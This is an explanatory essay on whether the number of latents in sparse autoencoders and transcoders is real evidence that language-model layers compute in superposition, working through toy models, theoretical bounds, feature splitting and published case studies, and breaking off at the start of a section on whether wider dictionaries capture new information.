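# Dictionary artifacts as an alternative explanation for apparent computation in superposition

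## Superposition, computation in superposition, and sparse dictionaries

In superposition, a neural network layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Computation in superposition is the stronger hypothesis that a layer also computes more nonlinear functions of its inputs than it has neurons. Some of the apparent support for this hypothesis comes from sparse dictionaries, interpretability tools that describe a network's activations as sums of a few learned directions. These dictionaries often have many more units, called latents, than the network has neurons. It is unclear how much of this surplus reflects the network itself, because the person who trains a dictionary chooses how many latents it has, and the training objective can favour some ways of dividing up the data regardless of what the network does.

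### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a list of numbers for each token from layer to layer. That list is an activation vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Part of each layer is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each neuron in the MLP takes the incoming vector x and computes one number from it, in the simplest case

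ReLU(w · x + b)

where training sets the weights w and the bias b, and ReLU(z) = max(0, z) turns negative numbers into zero. The MLP then multiplies each neuron's output by a vector belonging to that neuron and adds up the results. Everything in this recipe except the ReLU is linear. The neurons are the only places where the MLP can do something that a weighted sum cannot, which is why people measure its computation against its number of neurons.

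A feature is a variable that the network itself represents or uses, such as whether the text mentions a dog. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat features as directions. If feature i has value fᵢ and direction wᵢ, the activation vector is the sum

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

and the dot product of h with wᵢ reads feature i back. When the directions have length one and are perpendicular, this returns fᵢ exactly. But a space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. With more features than that, some directions overlap, and reading one feature picks up a little of the others. This is interference.

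Many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several unrelated things. This is weak evidence of superposition, though people often take it as a sign. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives a two-neuron counterexample. If each feature starts on its own neuron and both feature directions are then rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, yet the directions are still perpendicular and each feature still has a full dimension to itself. Superposition requires feature directions to overlap, and the neurons' responses alone don't show whether they do.

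### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition stores two features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, so their directions are exactly opposite. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. ReLU(h) is the readout for the first feature, and ReLU(−h) is the readout for the second.

| f₁ | f₂ | Probability | h | ReLU(h) | ReLU(−h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
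| 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | p² | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout fails only in the last row, where the two features cancel. Shi and colleagues calculate that the ReLU readout recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 89% when each feature is on a tenth of the time and 99% when it is on a hundredth of the time. The best linear readout recovers half of the variance at every p, because half of the variation in h comes from the other feature. Sharing the dimension therefore needs sparsity to make collisions rare and a nonlinearity to remove interference when the features don't collide. Giving the dimension to one feature and reading the other as always absent has an expected squared error of p, compared with 2p² for sharing, so sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one half.

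Elhage and colleagues asked whether training finds such arrangements. Their model maps a vector x of sparse features to a narrower layer, h = Wx, and reconstructs x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The training loss is the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. They trained models with two features and one dimension across a range of sparsities and relative importances, and the solutions switched abruptly between dropping one feature and storing both in opposite directions. With five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, the directions formed a regular pentagon. A version without the final ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. A slightly negative b also helps by removing small positive interference that the ReLU alone would let through.

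The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies that the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space can grow exponentially with its dimension. A layer of width m can therefore represent a number of features exponential in m, and a separate linear readout can recover each one to within a fixed tolerance, as long as only a bounded number are active at once.

### From storing features to computing them

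So far, the layer only has to store features it receives as input. Computing a feature means producing a value that no weighted sum of the inputs gives, such as "the text is a question and mentions a dog". For two inputs that are each 0 or 1, a single neuron can compute their AND, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. A layer that uses a separate neuron for each such function can compute at most as many functions as it has neurons. Computation in superposition means computing more nonlinear functions of sparse inputs than the layer has neurons.

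The word "more" in that definition is meaningful only relative to a list of target functions fixed independently of the readout, because weighted sums of a layer's neuron outputs already give infinitely many functions of the input. The required accuracy of the readout also matters. The ANDs of all pairs of inputs are linearly independent functions, and m neurons plus a constant span at most m + 1 dimensions, so linear readouts from a layer with too few neurons cannot compute all the ANDs exactly. They can approximate the ANDs, and a later nonlinearity can correct the errors.

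In an early example of computation in superposition, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compute the absolute value of each of 100 features with 40 hidden neurons. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the straightforward solution uses two neurons per feature and handles only 20 features. When inputs were dense, each neuron represented a single feature. When the features were sparse enough, the network spread them over shared neurons and approximated the function for more features than it had neurons. One motif in the weights controlled the resulting interference. Where a neuron pushed up the output of an unrelated feature, another neuron pushed that output down, and the final ReLU removed the negative remainder. Elhage and colleagues conjectured that ordinary networks noisily simulate much larger, sparser ones. Later work has looked for superposed computation in other trained toy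 networks.

### How shared neurons can compute every AND

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives an explicit design for the "universal AND" task, which is to compute the AND of all d(d − 1)/2 pairs of d input features. Each feature is 0 or 1, and at most k are on at once.

Each of the m neurons connects to a random subset of the inputs, with weight 1 on every connection and a bias of −1. A neuron therefore outputs the number of active inputs in its subset minus one, or zero if that is negative. It fires when at least two of its inputs are on, whichever two they are. One can read the AND of inputs A and B by averaging the outputs of all the neurons that connect to both.

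A numerical example shows why the average works. If there are 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron connects to each input with probability 0.1, then about 100 neurons connect to both A and B.

- If A and B are on and everything else is off, all 100 neurons output 1 and the average is 1.
- If A is on, B is off and some third input C is on, only the neurons that also connect to C fire. There are about 10 of them, so the average is about 0.1.
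- If A and B are both off and two other inputs are on, a neuron has to connect to all four inputs to fire. About one does, and the average is about 0.01.

A threshold at one half separates the first case from the others, and the same 10,000 neurons are used for all 499,500 pairs. A typical neuron connects to about 100 inputs, so it helps compute about 4,950 ANDs. Each AND is spread over about 100 neurons, so examining the neurons one at a time would not reveal an AND gate.

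The general proof follows the same cases. Hänni and colleagues set the connection probability to log²d/√m, so that each pair shares about log⁴d neurons, and bound the contribution of stray active inputs. For a fixed k, a width on the order of log⁸d/ε² brings every readout within ε of the correct value, and this width grows far more slowly than the number of pairs. If the inputs are in superposition, the layer must first recover them approximately, and the required width rises to about √d/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The design can also be used in deeper circuits if extra layers reduce the accumulated error.

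This is a rather idealised existence proof, with sparse Boolean features and asymptotic bounds. Shi and colleagues note that for a million inputs the factor log⁸d alone is about 25 billion. The proof doesn't show that training would find these weights, although Hänni and colleagues also prove that the ANDs can already be read from random networks.

### The cost of choosing what to compute

The universal AND computes one fixed collection of functions. A network that must be able to compute any collection faces a stricter limit, which Adler and Shavit (2024) derived with a counting argument in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. Each instance of their problem specifies an ordered list of d′ pairs of inputs, and the network must output the AND of each pair in that order. The same architecture must work for every such list, with only its parameters changing between lists.

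The same d′ pairs can be arranged in d′! orders, and each order defines a different function. The parameters must therefore have at least d′! distinguishable settings, which requires about d′ log d′ bits. A network with a constant number of layers, each with an m × m weight matrix, and a constant number of bits per weight holds on the order of m² bits, so m must be at least on the order of √(d′ log d′). Equivalently, a layer of width m can compute at most about m²/log m functions of this kind. By contrast, storing d′ features without computing these functions requires a width of only about log d′.

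The gap between those two figures is exponential. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, ignoring constant factors, m²/log₂m is about 1.4 million functions, far fewer than the number of features the layer could in principle store. Adler and Shavit come close to this limit with a network that computes any such list using on the order of √d′ · log d′ neurons, with both inputs and outputs in superposition. The results are exact after a threshold rounds the outputs. The construction assumes at most two active inputs, and the number of neurons needed rises exponentially as more become active.

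The lower bound holds even if the network makes mistakes on any fixed fraction of inputs below one half, but the proof takes that fraction over the d′ inputs that switch on exactly one listed pair. This restriction matters because no listed AND is true on typical inputs with two active features, so a network that always output zero would score very well on them. The bound is weaker when the outputs may come in any order.

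The bound applies to a family of functions, which is the most important restriction on what it implies about trained models. A single fixed function can need a much smaller network. For example, the width needed for the universal AND with superposed inputs grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of outputs, well under the square root in Adler and Shavit's bound. The results do not conflict, since a network that only ever computes one function needs no bits to specify which one. A trained language model is also one function. Adler and Shavit accept this and apply their bound to what an architecture could express before training. The bound therefore does not limit the number of features in a particular trained model, or show that any model comes near the limit for its architecture.

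### Sparse dictionaries

In the toy models the feature directions are there to inspect. In a language model nobody knows them in advance, and a sparse dictionary is an attempt to estimate them from data. The commonest kind is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, which rebuilds an activation vector x from itself. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), with z for the latent activations and ReLU as the nonlinearity, it is

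z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one latent. The matching column of W_dec is that latent's decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction x̂ when it is active. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty whose strength λ the experimenter sets.

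The number of entries in z is the dictionary's width. The experimenter picks it before training, and it is usually much larger than the number of entries in x. Width differs from L0, the number of latents active on a given input. A dictionary might have 100,000 latents and use 50 of them on any one token. People usually mean L0 when they talk about sparsity, but L0 changes in whole steps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Many dictionaries are therefore trained with a penalty on L1, the sum of the activations, written ‖z‖₁ above. Others fix L0 directly by keeping only a set number of the largest activations.

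L1 is an imperfect stand-in because it penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence. For a single latent with a unit-length decoder direction and correct activation a, the objective is (a − z)² + λz. This is smallest at z = a − λ/2, so the trained activation z is too small by λ/2. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, call this effect shrinkage. They address it by selecting the active latents separately from estimating how strongly each one activates, and applying the penalty only to the selection. In their experiments, this method needed half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) also quantifies shrinkage, in SAEs trained on models that play chess and Othello. Shrinkage is a small, well-understood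 example of a pattern in the latents that comes from the objective and would appear whatever the network was doing.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) aims for a dictionary in which every feature of the network has a latent close to it. This aim does not require every latent to match a feature, so a dictionary could satisfy it perfectly and still contain thousands of extra latents that match none. The literature tends to obscure this point by using "feature" for both the network's features and the dictionary's latents.

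An SAE describes the contents of a layer at one point and does not model how the network produced them. A transcoder comes closer to computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train a dictionary that takes the input x of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

with the objective

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

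The equations have the same form as the SAE's, and only the target has changed. They are also the equations of an MLP, so a transcoder is a wider, sparser MLP that imitates the original, and each of its latents is a ReLU neuron. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, have 163,840 latents for each MLP. Each latent is a nonlinear function of the original MLP's input, but this doesn't show that the original MLP computes that function. The ReLU behind each latent is part of the transcoder, which is trained to match the MLP's outputs with few and small activations, and the MLP may produce the same outputs in a different way.

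## How a count of latents is turned into evidence about computation

There is no direct way to count the functions that a trained layer computes, so people compare the number of latents in a dictionary with the number of neurons in the layer. Written out in full, the inference has five steps:

1. A dictionary trained on the layer has N live latents, meaning latents that activate on at least some inputs.
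2. Each live latent is a feature of the network.
3. Each feature is a separate nonlinear function that the layer computes.
4. N is larger than the number of neurons.
5. Therefore the layer computes in superposition.

The steps between the count and the conclusion about computation usually stay implicit. For example, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, a short announcement of a 2023 paper, simply compares 512 neurons with more than 4,000 features.

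Calling a latent live assumes only that it activates occasionally, even if it contributes nothing. Counting each live latent as a feature also assumes that latents and features match one to one, and several artifacts break that match. A wide dictionary can replace one latent with several narrower ones (feature splitting), include latents for combinations such as "red triangle" (composed latents), or represent one continuous variable with many latents that each cover part of its range (tiling). A more specific latent can also replace a general one on some inputs, so that the general latent unexpectedly fails to activate there (absorption).

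Treating a count of features as a count of functions computed by a layer assumes that the layer produced each feature's value, that the dictionary's own ReLU did not, and that the network later uses that value. These assumptions can be false even if every latent is a genuine feature.

### Seven latents per neuron

The paper behind the announcement is the best-documented case. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer language model whose MLP has 512 neurons. They then trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of the MLP's activation vectors. Most of their analysis concerns an SAE with 4,096 latents. Of these, 168 never activated on 100 million examples, and another 292 activated on fewer than one in a million. Removing both groups leaves 3,636 latents, about seven per neuron. The announcement's "more than 4,000" must therefore include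 some latents that the paper leaves out of its analysis.

Bricken and colleagues think the very rare latents come from the autoencoder's training and not from the transformer. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work in a comment published with the paper, found a more extreme case. His SAE had no dead latents, but more than half of its latents formed a cluster that fired very rarely, and nearly all the latents in the cluster had almost the same encoder weights. On one input, 95% of them fired together. The shared direction reappeared with new random seeds, which Nanda took as a sign that it is a real property of the model. But when he trained an SAE to avoid that direction, another cluster formed along a different direction, which looks more like an artifact. Either way, more than half of the live latents were detecting roughly one thing.

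The paper's claims are more careful than the five-step inference. Bricken and colleagues made their dictionaries wider than the layer because they already believed that the layer represents more features than it has neurons and can "correspondingly do more useful non-linear work". Because they assumed superposition when choosing the width, the width cannot also be evidence for it.

The number of interpretable latents is better evidence than the total number, and Bricken and colleagues list it among their reasons for becoming more confident in some version of the superposition hypothesis. One of them scored a sample of neurons and latents for interpretability on a scale up to 14, without knowing which were neurons. The median neuron scored 0, and the median slice of a latent's activation range scored 12. This is good evidence that latents are easier to understand than neurons, but it helps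 less with counting features, because a latent for half of a feature can be as easy to describe as a latent for all of it. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really composed of features, and they allow that the "correct number of features" may not be a well-posed question.

They also measured how much of the MLP's contribution to prediction survives when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the real activations. The 4,096-latent dictionary preserved 79% of it, and one with 131,072 latents preserved 94.5%. They regard such percentages as overestimates because the baseline is a model with its MLP switched off. In their informal experiments, a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP reached similar figures. If a small MLP can do that, a high percentage does not show that the original layer needed thousands of separate functions.

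### Width grows with the budget

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized production model, using dictionaries of three widths. The live counts for these dictionaries in the table are calculated from the paper's approximate shares of dead latents.

| Dictionary | Width | Dead latents | Live latents | Neurons in the layer |
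|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | 4,096 | 4% | 3,928 | 512 |
| Templeton and colleagues, small | 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | unpublished |
| Templeton and colleagues, medium | 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | unpublished |
| Templeton and colleagues, large | 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million | unpublished |

Even the definition of "live" differs across these rows. Templeton and colleagues call a latent dead if it never fires in a sample of 10 million tokens, while Bricken and colleagues used a sample ten times as large. A latent that fires once in 50 million tokens would probably count as dead under Templeton's criterion and live under Bricken's.

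The large dictionary is 32 times as wide as the small one and has about 11 times as many live latents. Templeton and colleagues also found that the best width rises roughly as a power law with the computing budget over the range they tested, so N depends heavily on how much compute is spent on the dictionary. This growth could reflect real features. If the model has a long tail of rare features, larger dictionaries should keep capturing more of them, and Templeton and colleagues report a systematic relationship between how often a concept occurs and how wide a dictionary must be to give it a latent. But the live count would also keep growing if larger dictionaries split the same features into finer pieces, and the training loss can fall in both cases.

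The paper gives no support for inferring computation from a count of latents. Anthropic has not published the size of the model, so the count cannot be compared with the number of neurons. Templeton and colleagues also say they lack rigorous methods for checking whether their latents capture what the model computes.

Transcoders have the same problem with width. MLPs in open language models typically have a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of neurons, so the 163,840-latent transcoders mentioned earlier had more latents than neurons before training started.

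### Where the dictionary reads

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream, the vector to which every layer of the network adds its output. They chose it partly because it is smaller than the MLP layer, so working with it takes less compute. A residual-stream SAE can at most show storage. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, might combine contributions from many earlier MLPs and from the attention layers, which move information between tokens. A latent for a single word might reflect only the vector with which the network first encoded that word. For a claim about storage, N should be compared with the number of dimensions in the stream. A claim about computation would require, at a minimum, comparing N with the number of neurons in all the earlier MLPs and removing the features that no MLP computed.

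Bricken and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the MLP's neuron activations just after the ReLUs, which is closer to the computation. But two neurons can pass an input through unchanged, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, so a latent may still represent a variable that the layer received rather than computed.

The encoder's own ReLU also helps separate the latents. As with the ANDs earlier, weighted sums of 512 neuron outputs can only approximate thousands of separate functions, and the latents become cleanly separate only once the encoder applies its thresholds.

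Bricken and colleagues similarly worried that a more powerful dictionary-learning algorithm might recover features the model cannot access. They preferred an SAE because its encoder closely resembles an MLP layer and should extract features about as well as one. This defence is reasonable for a deep network, where a later MLP could apply similar thresholds. But their own model has only one layer, so it has no later MLP, and the path from its MLP to the output scores is nearly linear.

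A transcoder provides more evidence about a layer's function, and Shi and colleagues accordingly treat transcoders as extending reconstruction from a layer's activations to its computation. But even a good fit does not establish how many functions the MLP computes, because the MLP may produce the same outputs in a different way.

### Readable functions and used functions

Even if a layer's activations really contain a readable value for far more functions than the layer has neurons, the network may use only a few of them. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide MLP with random weights already lets a linear readout approximate the AND of every pair of sparse inputs.

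In their proof, each input weight is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, and the biases are zero. The readout for the AND of inputs A and B is the average output of the neurons whose weights on A and B have the same sign, minus the average output of those whose weights have opposite signs. The averages below are in standard deviations of the weights, with all other inputs off.

| Inputs on | Same-sign average | Opposite-sign average | Difference |
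|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only or B only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Dividing the difference by 0.47 gives the AND. Other active inputs make the difference smaller and noisier, but averaging over more neurons compensates for this, and the number needed grows only as 1/ε² for an error of ε, up to logarithmic factors. The same neurons work for every pair of inputs. The network is untrained, and no later layer uses any of the ANDs. They are present because a ReLU's response to a combination of inputs can't be written as a sum of responses to each input.

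Under a permissive definition, a random layer therefore already computes in superposition, so a test that random layers pass provides little evidence about what training has produced. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this might explain Samuel Marks's 2024 observation that linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) can read arbitrary XORs of concepts from language models. XOR is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. It equals A + B − 2(A AND B), so a linear probe can read it once the AND is readable. They conclude that caution is needed about how many SAE latents correspond to features the model uses, and they think it unclear how much the success of sparse dictionaries supports the superposition hypothesis.

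The theorem is about linear readouts for functions specified in advance, whereas an SAE learns its latents from the activations. An SAE could still plausibly learn latents for ANDs that the network doesn't use. When A and B occur together, the layer's activations differ from the sum of what A and B produce separately, and a latent for the pair can reduce the resulting reconstruction error if the pair is common enough. The SAE's objective has no term for whether the rest of the network uses that difference.

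Interventions are the natural check. Shi and colleagues put a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of claims about features, and reserve the upper end for claims backed by an intervention and a measured change in behaviour. Bricken and colleagues intervened on a latent that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. When they set the latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron serves the same function, and 27 neurons have coefficients of at least 0.1 in the latent's direction.

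This is solid evidence that the model uses the direction, but weaker evidence for a count of features, because several other latents in the same dictionary also respond to Arabic script. If one feature had been split among these latents, removing any one of them could still damage the predictions.

### The argument from memorisation

There is good reason to expect computation in superposition even without counting latents. The language model GPT-2 can complete sentences about both Michael Jordan and Michael Phelps. It cannot load every fact it has stored about every Michael into the vector for the token "Michael", because only a limited number of features can be active at once (perhaps 30 to 100, judging from SAEs). It has to retrieve facts as the context narrows. "Michael", "Jordan" and a question about sport should together lead to "basketball", but "Michael" with "Phelps", or "Jordan"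 in a passage about the Middle East, should not. This retrieval is an AND of several cues. If MLPs perform it, as many researchers believe, and the model has memorised more facts than it has MLP neurons, it must compute more ANDs than it has neurons.

The weak point is the step from counting facts to counting ANDs. Once a neuron has detected Michael Jordan, its output vector can add "basketball", "Chicago" and "born in 1963" together, and later layers can select whichever is relevant. The three facts then require only one detection, plus selection machinery that can also be used for facts about other people. The number to compare with the neuron count is therefore closer to the number of people, places and phrases that the model can distinguish. For a model trained on a large part of the web, that number could still be far larger than the number of neurons.

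Bricken and colleagues found a similar example in their 512-neuron layer, where a chain of latents follows part of the stock legal phrase "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", apparently because the model has memorised it from software licences. They were somewhat surprised to find anything so narrow in such a small layer, and they offer it as an example of superposition. But the chain appears only in their larger dictionaries, so the doubts about wide dictionaries apply to this example, though not to the argument about Michael Jordan.

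The theorem about random networks also supports the case for superposed computation. If every AND is faintly readable before training, gradient descent can strengthen the ANDs that reduce the loss instead of building the mechanism from nothing. Hänni and colleagues present the result partly as evidence that real networks could learn such a scheme. They also expect the number of features a layer can compute with to be roughly the square of its width, and recommend dictionaries that grow accordingly. For 512 neurons the square is 262,144, twice the width of the largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, so the theory gives no reason to dismiss a large N outright.

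### How far artifacts can lower the count

The artifact explanation claims that N is too high. If ten latents are pieces of one feature, N is too high by nine. To bring the 3,636 latents in the main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues down to 512, artifacts would have to account for 86% of them. For a dictionary of width 131,072, the figure would be 99.6% if every latent were live. Whether splitting, composition and tiling are common enough to do this is an empirical question.

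Even a complete success would not show that the layer computes without superposition, because dictionaries also miss features. A dictionary that is too narrow can merge correlated features into a single latent, and features that are very rare in its training data may get no latent. Templeton and colleagues describe their own collection of millions of live latents as incomplete. In the earlier example of the universal AND, 10,000 neurons compute the ANDs of 499,500 pairs of inputs. A dictionary with latents for only the 5,000 most common pairs would have half as many latents as the layer has neurons, although the layer computes about 50 ANDs per neuron.

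## Feature splitting: more latents from the same features

Feature splitting, where a wider dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones, is the simplest way a dictionary can end up with more latents than the network has features. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) split into three in a wider dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary ASCII text. The model may well distinguish these cases itself, but such splits improve the training objective whether or not it does.

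### Why splitting lowers the loss

Suppose a feature comes in two equally common subtypes, with activation vectors (1, δ) and (1, −δ). A single latent has to cover both, so its natural decoder direction is (1, 0), and it misses the second coordinate every time. Two latents can point at the two subtypes exactly. With δ = 0.5 and a penalty weight λ of 0.4, and allowing for the shrinkage of λ/2 described earlier, the losses are:

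| Dictionary | Active latents per input | Squared error | Sparsity penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent | 1 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Two latents | 1 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

The penalty rises a little because the subtype vectors are longer than the part they share, but the error falls by much more. Each input still activates only one latent, so L0 stays the same. In this example, splitting gives a lower loss whenever λ is below 1 + √(1 + δ²). That threshold is above 2, and the single latent stops activating once λ reaches 2, so splitting is better at every λ for which the single latent is active.

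A wider dictionary could instead use its extra latents for features that have none yet. Whether this lowers the loss more than splitting depends on how often each feature occurs. For example, one feature might be active on 10% of tokens and have a small subtype difference (δ² = 0.05), while a separate feature of length 1 is active on one token in a thousand. At λ = 0.4, splitting the common feature lowers the average loss about six times as much as giving the rare feature its first latent. A dictionary can therefore contain many split features while still missing others.

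### Splitting without subtypes

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, constructed a case where, unlike in the example above, the data has no subtypes. Each data point is either μ or −μ, with equal probability, plus independent standard normal noise in each of 100 dimensions. The vector μ has length 2, which is enough to tell the two clusters apart more than 95% of the time. The only structure is one binary variable, so the ideal dictionary has two latents, pointing along μ and −μ.

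For each penalty weight λ, Makelov and colleagues searched for the encoder scale and bias that gave this two-latent dictionary its lowest loss. They compared it with an untrained dictionary of 1,000 latents. To build the larger one, they drew 1,000 vectors from the same mixture as the data, used scaled copies as encoder weights and unit-length copies as decoder directions, and gave every latent the same negative bias. They tuned only the scale for each λ.

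The random dictionary had a lower total loss than the best two-latent dictionary at every λ compared, from 0 to about 7. Above that, the best two-latent dictionary responds to fewer than 2% of the data points, so there is little left to compare. Overfitting can't explain the result, because the construction doesn't depend on any particular training sample. SAEs with many latents trained on this data also reliably learned solutions with many active latents.

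The noise explains why the random dictionary does better. A data point has an average squared length of 104, of which 100 is noise. The ideal latents can only reconstruct the component along μ, which accounts for 5, so they leave 99 unreconstructed even without a sparsity penalty. Among 1,000 random latents, a few will usually point in roughly the same direction as the noise in a given data point.

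A rough calculation shows the effect of the penalty. A latent whose decoder direction has a dot product of a with the data point can lower the loss by (a − λ/2)², as long as a is larger than λ/2. For the correct ideal latent, a averages 2. For the best aligned of the 1,000 random latents, it is typically about 3.4. At λ = 3, the ideal latent lowers the loss by roughly 1 on average, and the best random one by roughly 4. A larger λ raises the threshold equally for both dictionaries, so it doesn't favour the ideal one. Retuning the scale keeps poorly aligned latents inactive as the threshold rises.

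This example shows that tuning the penalty weight or adding data will not always stop a wide dictionary from splitting a feature. Counting latents here would give 1,000 for a single binary variable. However, the example is only an existence proof, and its noise is five times as long as the feature vector. In a language model, much of the variation around one feature comes from other features, which have structure of their own.

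### Measuring splits with probes

Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE can score well on standard evaluations while splitting one feature among several latents. Detecting a split requires a feature that the experimenter can label independently. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used the first letter of a token as that feature. They tested SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models.

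They use k-sparse probing. They train a linear classifier on all the latents with an L1 penalty, keep the k latents with the largest weights, and train a new classifier on those alone. They score it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged tokens that start with the letter) and recall (the share of tokens starting with the letter that the classifier flags). If F1 rises by more than 0.03 when k increases by one, they count the additional latent as part of a split.

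In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, for example, one latent responds to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L". A probe for the letter L improves markedly when it can use both, but a second latent makes little difference for the letter N. Across SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, Chanin and colleagues found more splitting when fewer latents were active per token. This fits the mechanism above, since using one specific latent is usually sparser than using a general latent plus a correction.

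They chose the 0.03 threshold after looking at clear cases, where F1 jumped by between 0.05 and 0.1. This threshold can miss a lot of splitting. If one latent covers 95% of a feature's tokens with no false positives and another covers the remaining 5%, the second raises F1 only from 0.974 to 1, so the split isn't counted. A feature divided into 50 equal pieces would count as only eight, because each piece after the eighth raises F1 by less than 0.03. The measure can also pick up absorption, where a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs. And a jump in F1 doesn't show whether the distinction comes from the model or the dictionary. The model could easily have separate features for "l" and "L", in which case two latents would be the right number.

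### Two cases in GPT-2

In the indirect-object task, a language model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Makelov and colleagues describe each sentence by three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and position, a binary attribute for which name comes first.

To find out how GPT-2 Small represents the attributes, they computed one vector per attribute value by averaging the model's activations over all sentences with that value and subtracting the overall mean. Three such vectors approximate an activation well, and swapping one of them changes an attribute almost as effectively as substituting the activation from a sentence with the other value. The two interventions led to the same next-token prediction in more than 80% of cases. One vector for each of the two positions is therefore enough to control how the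 model uses position in this task.

SAEs trained on the same activations instead spread position over ten or more latents in one attention head near the end of the model. Each latent responded to a small subset of the sentences with a given position, and these subsets barely overlapped and had no clear meaning. Makelov and colleagues found similar position latents across random seeds and training datasets more often than chance would predict, so randomness in training does not fully explain the splitting. They add that the splitting need not count as a failure of the SAE, since a binary attribute may not belong to the sparsest description of the activations. This is a fair defence of the SAE as a compression method, but it implies that the latents need not be the variables the model uses.

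At this same head, the SAEs had too many latents for one attribute and too few for another, the repeated name. That name can take 216 values in the dataset, but even with dictionaries of up to 8,192 latents, the SAEs never had good latents for more than 22 of them. This is apparently because the vectors for the repeated name are slightly shorter than those for the other name.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) changed the training objective in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small's residual stream to preserve the model's output probabilities, with an additional term for matching the activations in later layers. Unlike the ordinary SAE objective, this one doesn't reward reconstructing variation that has no effect later in the model. Every dictionary started with 46,080 latents. The table compares the number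 of live latents in pairs of SAEs that damage the model's predictions by similar amounts.

| Layer | Live latents, ordinary SAE | Live latents, end-to-end SAE | Loss increase, ordinary | Loss increase, end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41,000 | 18,000 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| 6 | 26,000 | 15,000 | 0.144 | 0.124 |
| 10 | 33,000 | 25,000 | 0.122 | 0.144 |

The end-to-end SAEs need 24% to 56% fewer live latents, although the comparison at layer 10 slightly favors them because the end-to-end SAE there degrades the model more.

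Splitting probably doesn't account for the whole difference in the table. End-to-end training can also drop distinct features that the model represents but hardly uses. For example, Braun and colleagues found a direction that matters little to the model's output, which the ordinary SAE reconstructs faithfully and the end-to-end SAE does not. At layer 6, latents in the ordinary SAE lie closer to their nearest neighbours, as one would expect from splitting, but the average cosine similarity is only 0.04 higher. Braun and colleagues also found that raising the learning rate reduces the number of live latents in any of their SAEs, with little harm up to a point, so the count depends on the optimiser as well as the objective. Even the largest reduction is well short of the 86% needed to bring the main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues down to one latent per neuron, though that dictionary comes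 from a different model and kind of layer.

### New information or the same information again

The opposing view is that the extra latents in wider dictionaries capture more of the model's structure. For example, a narrow dictionary's base64 latent would combine three features that a wide dictionary represents separately. A reconstruction error that falls with width is consistent with both views.

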